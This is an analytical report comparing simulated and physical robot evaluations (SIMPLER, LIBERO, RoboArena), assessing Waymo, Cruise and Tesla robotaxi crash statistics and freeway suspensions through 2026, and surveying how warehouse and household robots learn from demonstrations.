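A modular system, a classical system and an end-to-end policy each succeeded in about 80% of searches on a simulator benchmark. In physical trials in homes, the modular system succeeded in 90% of searches, the classical system in 80% and the end-to-end policy in 23%.

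The study's summary describes the end-to-end result as falling from 77% to 23%, but those figures come from two different versions of the policy. Before visiting the six homes, the researchers tried four versions in one home and in a simulated replica of it. Each middle row below adds one change to the version above it.

| System | Simulator benchmark | Replica of one home | The real home |
|---|---|---|---|
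| End-to-end, as trained for the benchmark | 77% | 80% | 0 of 10 |
| Trained with the robot's own camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0 of 10 |
| Object recognition trained on real photographs | 61% | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Final stage of trial-and-error training left out | 48% | 50% | 3 of 10 |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 9 of 10 |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 9 of 10 |

The version that scored 77% on the benchmark never succeeded in the real home. The researchers tested the 48% version in all six homes, and its success rate was 25 points lower there than on the benchmark. Part of that drop may be because the robot had only 200 steps per search in the homes, compared with 500 on the benchmark.

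The benchmark scores put the four end-to-end versions in almost exactly the reverse order of their success in the real home, with a correlation of −0.97. Ten searches per version is very few, but a developer who chose the version that scored best in the simulator would have ended up with one that hardly worked. Including the modular and classical systems changes the correlation to +0.41, so a simulator's rank agreement depends heavily on which policies are compared.

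Gervet and colleagues trace the end-to-end failures mainly to the simulator's images. An object-recognition program trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on similar images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end policy makes a long series of decisions from such images, so its mistakes accumulate. The modular system's learned part works from the map instead of camera images. The map is divided into 5 cm squares and looks much the same whether the home is real or simulated. The researchers could also give the modular system an object recogniser trained on real images without retraining the rest, whereas the end-to-end policy had to be retrained.

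The modular system's results in simulation and in real homes matched well, but its failures had different causes in the two settings. Depth camera errors caused five of its six failures in the homes. Noise made open doorways look blocked, and mirrors and television screens produced false readings. The benchmark assumed a perfect depth camera. Misidentified objects caused more than half of the failures in the benchmark, often because the scans were poor, but none of the failures in the homes. A developer relying on the simulator would have worked on object recognition when the robot needed a better depth sensor.

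### How SIMPLER copies a scene

Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving between them, because so much depends on contact. Li and colleagues, who devised the MMRV measure of ranking errors, did so while building SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two well-known laboratory set-ups. They did not try to make exact copies. The aim was a simulator just realistic enough to put policies in the right order. The policies had trained on data from physical robots, and the researchers matched the simulator to the laboratory in four main steps:

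1. They replayed recorded movements in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until its gripper followed the recorded path.
2. They erased the robot and the movable objects from a photograph of the real scene and used the result as a backdrop.
3. They copied colours and textures from real images onto the simulated objects and arm.
4. They adjusted the camera and robot until the edges of fixed objects, such as the table, lined up with those in the real view.

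The physics was cruder. The team gave each object a uniform density, which it got from a search engine or a chatbot. Varying an empty can's mass, the gripper's friction and the stiffness of a cabinet's joints within plausible limits changed success rates by up to 15 percentage points, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

Appearance mattered more, but making only part of a scene realistic did not always help. In a test of three policies on drawers, the average difference between simulated and physical success was 27 points with no visual matching and 14 points with full matching. With a realistic backdrop and drawers but an unmatched arm, the simulated ranking of the policies was less accurate than with no matching (an MMRV of 0.14 instead of 0.09). Li and colleagues think inconsistencies between parts of a scene confuse the policies.

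One experiment used the simulator to predict how changing the robot arm's appearance would affect two policies. In simulation, Octo-Base never picked up a can when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was much less sensitive to the change. When the researchers covered the physical arm in gift-wrapping paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. This is better evidence for a simulator than a correlation calculated after the fact, because the physical result could easily have contradicted the prediction.

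Building SIMPLER's scenes took some manual work, especially for drawers, so later projects have tried to automate it. According to *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), PolaRiS reconstructs scenes from videos of real ones, but it covers only tabletop tasks and reconstructs only part of the surroundings. *SimFoundry* (2026) generates scenes automatically and, like SIMPLER, uses Pearson's r and MMRV to measure its agreement with physical trials.

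### Good rankings and unreliable success rates

Li and colleagues tested six policies on a Google robot and three on a smaller arm called WidowX. Most policies had between 24 and 75 physical trials per task. The exception was an early version of Google's RT-1 that appeared untrained. The operators stopped its drawer test after two trials because they feared it would damage the robot. The following table shows the published success rates averaged over the policies.

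| Task | Policies | Physical success | Simulated success | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 6 | 64% | 52% | 0.98 |
| Move one object near another | 6 | 46% | 33% | 0.86 |
| Open or close a drawer | 6 | 52% | 42% | 0.92 |
| Open a drawer and put an apple in it | 6 | 14% | 7% | 0.97 |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 3 | 25% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 3 | 11% | 7% | 0.58 |
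| Stack two blocks | 3 | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 3 | 22% | 33% | 0.99 |

The simulator underestimated success rates on seven tasks, by 3 to 13 percentage points, and overestimated them by 11 on the aubergine task. It still ranked the policies well on most tasks, so their order was more reliable here than their success rates. A fixed correction would not make the rates accurate, because the error also varied between policies on the same task. For example, the fully trained version of RT-1 picked up the can in about 86% of both physical and simulated trials, while a version saved 15% of the way through training succeeded in 92% of physical trials but only 71% of simulated ones.

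*AutoEval*, the study of automated physical testing, judged SIMPLER less favourably. It found good agreement between simulated and physical results on some tasks, such as opening a drawer, but concluded that the simulator's accuracy depends too much on the policy to be reliable. One policy did poorly with a simulated aubergine and well with a physical one, which is the opposite of the gap in the table. So even for much the same task, nobody can say in advance whether the simulator will underestimate or overestimate a policy's physical performance.

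In both *SIMPLER* and *AutoEval*, open-loop tests, which measure how closely a policy reproduces recorded actions without carrying out the task, predicted physical success less well than simulation did. When Li and colleagues ranked policies on the Google robot this way in *SIMPLER*, the average correlation with physical success was only 0.31. In *AutoEval* the correlation was negative. Open-loop tests have the same weakness in driving.

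### What a handful of policies can show

High correlations are easier to get when some policies are very bad. On the can task, the success rates of SIMPLER's six policies ranged from 13% to 92% in physical trials, and almost any reasonable simulator would tell the best from the worst. Among the best four (76% to 92%), the correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.62, and the policy that did best physically came third in the simulator. But with 75 trials each, its physical lead over the fully trained version of RT-1 could easily be chance, so the physical order is also uncertain.

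The perfect correlation for block stacking means very little. Two of the three policies never succeeded in simulation or in the physical trials, and the third succeeded in about three of 24 physical trials. When two policies score zero in both settings, r is exactly 1 as long as the third scores anything above zero in both.

The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation shows how much depends on the number of policies, n:

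tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

With three policies, the formula for a confidence interval divides by zero and gives no interval. With six, a measured correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true value from 0.43 to 0.99. Kadian and colleagues tested nine policies and found a correlation of 0.84, which gives a range from 0.41 to 0.97. A study would need about 31 policies to show that a measured correlation of 0.9 reflects a true one above 0.8. Running more trials of each policy makes each data point more accurate but does not increase the number of points.

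The formula also assumes that the policies are a random sample, but three of the six tested in SIMPLER were stages of the same program, and developers mostly want to compare policies that do not exist yet.

Some researchers pool tasks to get more data points. *H2RBench* compares four methods on each task, which it describes as too few for a stable rank correlation, so it calculates the correlation over 16 pairs of method and task. Pooling can give a simulator a high score just for reflecting which tasks are hard. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 85% and 90% of physical trials on an easy task and 10%, 15% and 20% on a hard one, while a simulator gives them 90%, 85% and 80% on the easy task and 20%, 15% and 10% on the hard one. The simulator reverses the order of the policies on both tasks, yet the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.97. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for ranking errors within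 tasks, which would reveal these reversals.

### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

Many robot benchmarks have no physical counterpart. LIBERO, one of the most popular, is a set of 130 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Researchers often use it to test vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They typically train a model on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on. By October 2026 the best reported success rate was 98.6%, according to *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a competing policy.

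Two studies from 2025 asked what such scores measure. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes those above 90% largely to "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set" rather than to an understanding of the instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered the tasks in seven ways and measured how often models still succeeded. These are its results for OpenVLA, an open-source model, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version:

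| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 35% | 93% |
| Lighting | 8% | 89% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23% | 80% |
| Noise in the images | 15% | 76% |
| Layout of the objects | 29% | 74% |
| Camera position | 1% | 56% |
| Robot's starting position | 4% | 32% |
| All changes | 16% | 70% |

A new background hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT, so it had not simply memorised its training images. It had trouble with a new starting position, which suggests that it had learned particular movements from particular places and could not adapt them.

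With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99% of the time in the tasks that vary the object to be handled, but only 53% in those that vary the goal. In the goal tasks the scene stays the same, so the instruction is the only clue to what the robot should do. In the other tasks the model could probably recognise the task from the picture and rely little on the words, which fits the explanation in *LIBERO-PRO*.

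These drops in success rate all occurred in simulation. OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell about 27 points from about 97% on the original tasks, which is about twice SIMPLER's largest average gap between simulation and reality on any task. Small changes to a scene can therefore be a bigger problem than imperfect physics for a policy trained and tested on the same few scenes.

Physical robots seem sensitive to some of the same changes. Li and colleagues moved the camera for two versions of RT-1 in SIMPLER and compared the results with earlier tests of the same change on a physical table-top robot. The move lowered the two versions' scores by 47 and 39 points in simulation, and by 46 and 38 points in the physical tests. The results matched less closely for new table surfaces, which lowered one version's score by 14 points in simulation and 39 in the physical tests.

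Models have since improved a good deal on the altered tasks. The policy in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tests overall, and in 96% of those with a new starting position, the change that had hurt OpenVLA-OFT most. It was fine-tuned on LIBERO's official demonstrations, without the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several competing models had. It still failed nearly seven times as often on the altered tasks (12.2%) as on the originals (1.8%), and changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

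The improvement may also be partly specific to the seven published changes. Once a benchmark is public, researchers keep the methods that do well on it, as they did with the original LIBERO. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) introduces another altered version and measures how far each policy's score drops from its score on the unaltered tasks. This separates robustness from general skill, but it will be informative only until developers optimise for it too.

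### RoboArena's physical comparisons

Another way to stop developers from preparing for a test is to let other people choose the tasks. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a network of seven academic institutions with the same type of robot arm and cameras. An evaluator picks any task and scene, runs two policies on it without knowing which is which, and compares them. The first round covered seven general-purpose policies in more than 600 paired trials.

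Researchers still stage the scenes in these tests, but the scenes vary far more than in a single laboratory. Evaluators also can't favour their own policy, because they don't know which one is running. The study found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at one site.

Seven policies make 21 pairs, so 600 trials spread evenly allow about 29 comparisons per pair. One policy would have to win at least 21 of the 29 for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. Comparisons with other policies also help, because if policy A beats policy C more often than policy B does, A is probably better than B. But the top-ranked policy may still not be good enough for a buyer, since a policy that succeeds in 30% of trials can rank first if the others succeed in 20%.

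Kim and colleagues used RoboArena's results to check MolmoSpaces, a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. Its simulated tests sample many different rooms and objects, whereas SIMPLER copies the places where the physical trials happened. The tests included three related models, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, all fine-tuned on data from the type of robot that RoboArena uses. The newer models generally did better than the older ones.

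For picking up objects, the simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with the results of 752 physical trials. If no policies tied, a rank correlation of 0.98 implies at least eight policies, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven lowers it to 0.96. With eight policies, the Pearson correlation would have a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.99. These results are among the best evidence that a simulator can rank policies without copying the test site. The correlations for opening and closing tasks were also positive, but they came from fewer physical trials and had wider margins of error.

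The comparison cannot show how large the gap is, because RoboArena gives partial credit, while a simulated pick counts as a success if the robot lifts the object by at least 1 cm.

Even the ranking of similar models depends on details of the test. π0 trailed π0.5 by 14 points in the simulator with one wording of the instruction, but the difference was less than one point with wording more common in their training data. Covering the camera on the robot's wrist cut π0.5's success rate to 2%, and covering the other camera cut it to 20%. The models also sometimes picked up an object and put it down again before time ran out, so their scores depended on whether the test ended at the first success.

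## Driverless taxi services and their safety record, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Waymo first ran cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads near Phoenix. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. That is enough driving to measure injury rates directly instead of inferring them from tests.

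### Waymo's expansion and Cruise's closure

Waymo's driverless taxi service was tiny for years. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million driverless miles.

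In the second quarter of 2026, the five areas added about 50 million miles, or almost 4 million a week. Recall notices show the fleet's size because a software fault usually affects every car. A June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and two in November covered 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). By then Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), although other reports list 13.

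Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, opened a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2022. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the software had not detected that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company took its driverless cars off the road everywhere. Federal regulators later penalised it for not reporting the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

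Cruise's crash rate is hard to establish because the company published too little about its mileage. Teoh and colleagues count 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Waymo had 16 such crashes that year, over 9.1 million miles. Cruise may have driven more or fewer miles, and in different places, so these counts alone don't show which company's cars were safer.

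### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports include many minor collisions that human drivers would rarely report. Most data on human crashes come from police records, which omit a large share of them. Comparing the raw figures would therefore make driverless cars look more dangerous relative to human drivers than they are.

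Waymo builds its baseline in four steps:

1. It collects police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
3. It gives each part of a county a weight that matches the miles its own cars drive there.
4. For crashes with any reported injury, it assumes that the police miss 32%, which is NHTSA's national estimate.

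A company counts its own crashes per mile its own cars drive, so the comparable human rate must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, which involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles.

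The correction for unreported crashes is

corrected rate = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

which raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo applies it only to the broadest injury category. Its published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
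| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The finding of a reduction therefore doesn't depend on the 32% estimate, which is national and may not fit individual cities because police practice varies.

The 95% figure is based on three crashes. If the human rate is exact, that count is consistent with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo publishes no separate rate for deaths because it has driven too few miles to find a statistically significant difference. Its total mileage is still just short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

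### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the companies' records rather than adding missing ones to the human record. They identified 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and excluded those on private property or under manual control. They then read the written account of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted the 159 of 736 crashes (22%) for which they answered "yes" or "maybe."

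Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

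The two studies agree less closely on individual cities. The first two columns of figures below give human drivers' injury crashes per million miles, with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes removed so that the two columns are comparable.

| City | Waymo's baseline | IIHS baseline | Waymo's reduction, injury crashes | IIHS reduction, all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 | 71% | 76% |
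| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 | 90% | 35% |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 | 84% | 3% increase |

Waymo's baseline and that of Teoh and colleagues are almost the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's method is more sensible in principle, because dense streets have more crashes per mile, but it makes the result sensitive to the weights. Waymo's corrected San Francisco baseline has dropped from 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in an earlier edition of its figures to 6.71, probably in part because the service has spread into the suburbs.

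San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. Excluding the city lowers the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 73%, and also removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers it to 60%. Waymo's cars therefore almost certainly injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of street, but the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the human baseline.

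The Austin exception is almost certainly noise. Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there by the end of 2024 and had two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Two crashes are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo's later figures cover 38 times as many miles in Austin.

The IIHS study also has weaknesses. Its coding relies on judgement, and the written accounts are often vague. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes" and 16% of those they had marked "no", so the judgements seem reasonable. The researchers also relied on Waymo for its mileage, and two of them have worked with Waymo's researchers on guidelines for this kind of comparison. This hardly discredits the result, but it makes the two studies less independent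 than they look.

### Objections and replies

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this and write that beating the average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Another complaint is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones, so vehicle age appears to explain little of the difference.

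Driverless cars are often empty, which must exaggerate the reduction in injuries somewhat. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. But airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo is carrying anyone, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%. An empty car is also no safer for pedestrians, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured them.

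Waymo's results partly support some critics' suspicion that its cars brake unexpectedly and that other drivers run into them. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at junctions between vehicles on different paths, and these rear-end crashes make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, but with only 13 such crashes the true difference could be zero. Waymo's cars don't seem to be rear-ended more often than human-driven ones, but their safety advantage is much smaller in rear-end crashes than in junction crashes.

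Cheap robotaxis might also put more traffic on the roads. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the safety benefit. This understates its case, because if its cars have 18% of the human injury crash rate, more than 5.5 robotaxi miles would have to replace each human-driven mile before injury crashes increased. The argument fails for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, because their trips replace no human driving.

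### What remote assistance can do

Waymo's cars can request remote assistance when they cannot interpret a scene. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance programme consistent with good industry practice. Its safety figures include every crash that happened while this assistance was available, so they measure the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff. They do not show how often the cars request assistance.

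Federal crash records are also of limited use, because their single category for remote operators does not separate people who give advice from people who steer. All the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues found in that category involved Cruise vehicles. Waymo's crashes were listed under "none", although Waymo is known to use remote assistance.

Remote help suits city streets, where a car can stop and wait for it. On a freeway, stopping may be more dangerous than carrying on. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 500 feet in five seconds. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, speaking in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), says delay is a major difficulty at such speeds. He also says that the remote staff step in at the car's request. This is a more basic limitation, because a car that fails to detect a problem will not request help.

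### Failures that cause no crash

Crash rates don't include the harm a driverless car causes by blocking an ambulance, though even a five-minute delay can be serious for the person waiting. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles and held up traffic in San Francisco.

Waymo's cars might also slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA reports that by 20 April 2026 Waymo had restricted service in bad weather and changed its maps across the fleet while it worked on a permanent remedy. The restriction made passengers safer by limiting the conditions in which the cars operated, but it did not improve how they deal with water.

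Waymo has had trouble with school buses for longer. American drivers must stop while a bus flashes its red lights and children get on or off. Waymo's cars would stop and then set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company updated its software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the violations under review came after it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

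One fault that did cause a collision resembles the one in the Uber crash. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of Waymo's filing on the car blog AutoSpies, describes a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to, but after passing vehicles hid the officer, it moved off and hit another vehicle. Uber's software had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and Waymo's apparently failed to follow the officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November.

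Crashes and violations of this kind are rare, and a fleet can have many of them and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. They matter to a forecaster because regulators act on them, as when California took Waymo off its freeways over incidents that hurt nobody.

### The freeway suspensions of 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, and later in Austin and Miami. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said freeways had been a goal since the Google project began in 2009, and called driving on them "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Waymo suspended its freeway rides twice within a year of the launch.

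| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Cars enter closed construction zones near Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| Late July | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame |
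| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more cars drive into closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed freeway lanes |

The dates and counts for April and May come from The Washington Times (2026) and from the company's filing, as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car could drive into the cones because it failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, the software might have detected the cones and still selected the closed lane as the safer option.

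The summer's new software was meant to detect construction zones and keep Waymo's cars out of them (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Holt (2026) reported the cars' return to freeways on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. But 11 cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The last three did so three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating domain to keep its cars away from closures.

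California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless freeway rides in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the department cited the incidents of 5 and 6 November and similar ones on 18 May. The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows it has corrected the faults. The ban applies only to California, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere too. In late November the rides were still suspended in all five markets while the company worked on a remedy. It continued to test on freeways with people behind the wheel, which Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says it could do outside California.

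Thirteen cars entered closed zones before the repair and eleven after it, so the repair was incomplete. The new software may still have helped, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage and the cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn. At least 18 of the 24 incidents fell on four days. Waymo's thousands of cars run the same software, so a set of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next, whereas human drivers seldom follow one another into a closed lane for the same reason.

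Self-driving cars have struggled with roadworks since the 1990s. Dickmanns's saloon failed at nearly all the roadworks it encountered in 1995, and orange cones stopped a Google car in Mountain View almost twenty years later. Sensors are far better now, but a closure still changes the road without changing the map, so the car has to work out where to drive from a few cones and perhaps a worker's gestures.

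### Tesla's first robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. At first an employee known as a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. An early count gave nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles, or 18 per million. The same nine crashes can look terrible or ordinary, depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Tesla, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio |
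|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, against police-reported crashes in the United States | 18 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| All nine, against crashed vehicles in police reports from Austin | 18 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, with an allowance for unreported human crashes | 18 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Only the 22% that a person might report, against police reports from Austin | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The first row contains the error described earlier, because it compares crashed vehicles with crashes. The third uses the NHTSA estimates, also used by Waymo, that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of other crashes are not reported to the police. The last row uses the share of reportable crashes from the IIHS study, which probably favors Tesla. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold for property damage on 16 June 2025, just before Tesla's service opened, so Tesla no longer had to report many of the minor contacts that were common in the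 earlier records.

Tesla has withheld the written accounts of its crashes as confidential, so outsiders cannot separate a scraped bumper from a serious collision, as Teoh and colleagues did with Waymo's reports. They also cannot tell whether Tesla's remote staff were advising the cars or steering them.

Tesla's crash rate is better compared with Waymo's than with the human average, because both companies report to the same regulator. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reports in 50 million miles in the IIHS data, or 7.4 per million, under the older and stricter reporting rules. Tesla's early rate was more than twice that, even with safety monitors on board. It is based on only nine crashes, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 34 per million, which barely excludes Waymo's rate. If Tesla had actually driven 600,000 miles, the interval would include Waymo's rate.

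The monitors make Tesla's early crash rate even harder to interpret, because it leaves out any crash they prevented. The rate also covers only the first months of a small service. It is a poor guide to the cars Tesla runs now, because crash rates can change as a service grows. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024 as its mileage quadrupled.

### New cities and new kinds of road

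Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles, and it was still 82% at 220 million and 271 million. Waymo (2026) included Atlanta for the first time in the 220-million-mile figure. Because these totals are cumulative, the reduction over the latest 100 million miles must have been about the same as before. A programme that worked only on familiar streets would have done worse as it expanded into new areas.

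The percentages for individual cities vary widely, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, but most of that variation comes from the human drivers. Waymo's own rate runs only from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the corrected human baseline runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This matters for anyone predicting how the cars will do in the next city. Suppose a forecaster had known only the results for Phoenix:

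| City | Forecast if Waymo's crash rate carries over | Forecast if its percentage reduction carries over | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.56 | 1.94 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 0.56 | 1.86 | 0.81 |

In three of the four cities, the crash rate carried over much better than the percentage did. Atlanta's figure is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate there could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. Waymo picked the cities and decided when each was ready, which makes them easier tests than four cities chosen at random. None of the four gets much snow. Waymo now carries passengers in Denver, which does, but has not yet published a crash rate for that city.

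None of these crash rates covers freeways, because Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. The long demonstrations of the 1990s took place on freeways, and Google's team started there too, but Waymo carried passengers on city streets for five years before it opened a freeway to them. The demonstrations gave a misleading idea of which roads would come first because, although an empty freeway lane is easy to follow, a mistake at 65 mph is far more dangerous and the car has less time to correct it.

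## Robots at work in warehouses, factories and homes, 2022 to 2026

Much less field data exists for robots that handle objects than for driverless taxis. Amazon has published a careful count of 100,000 attempts at one warehouse job, and BMW has published totals from a ten-month factory pilot. Most of the evidence about homes comes from staged tests run by the robots' makers. Robots have generally done better where people arranged the surroundings for them, so a success rate from a warehouse isn't a reliable guide to performance in a kitchen.

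### How the robots learn

Many of these policies learn by imitation. A person teleoperates a robot through a chore many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The policy then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Even a narrow skill can take many demonstrations. The start-up Physical Intelligence recorded 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

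Companies now usually pretrain a policy on a large, varied dataset, then fine-tune it on examples of a particular chore. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained policy. It cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 physical trials and 47,000 simulated ones. On nearly all tasks, the pretrained policy did at least as well as policies trained for that task alone.

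Collecting the data with teleoperated robots is slow, because every hour of it takes up a robot and an operator. For *RDT2*, a general-purpose policy, people instead used a portable hand-held device to gather more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, records people doing everyday activities. It built a phone app for this after outside suppliers could not deliver enough data of the right quality, according to its *Introducing Index*. More than 86,000 people contribute each week, and the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. At that rate, it gains 10,000 hours of video in less than five hours.

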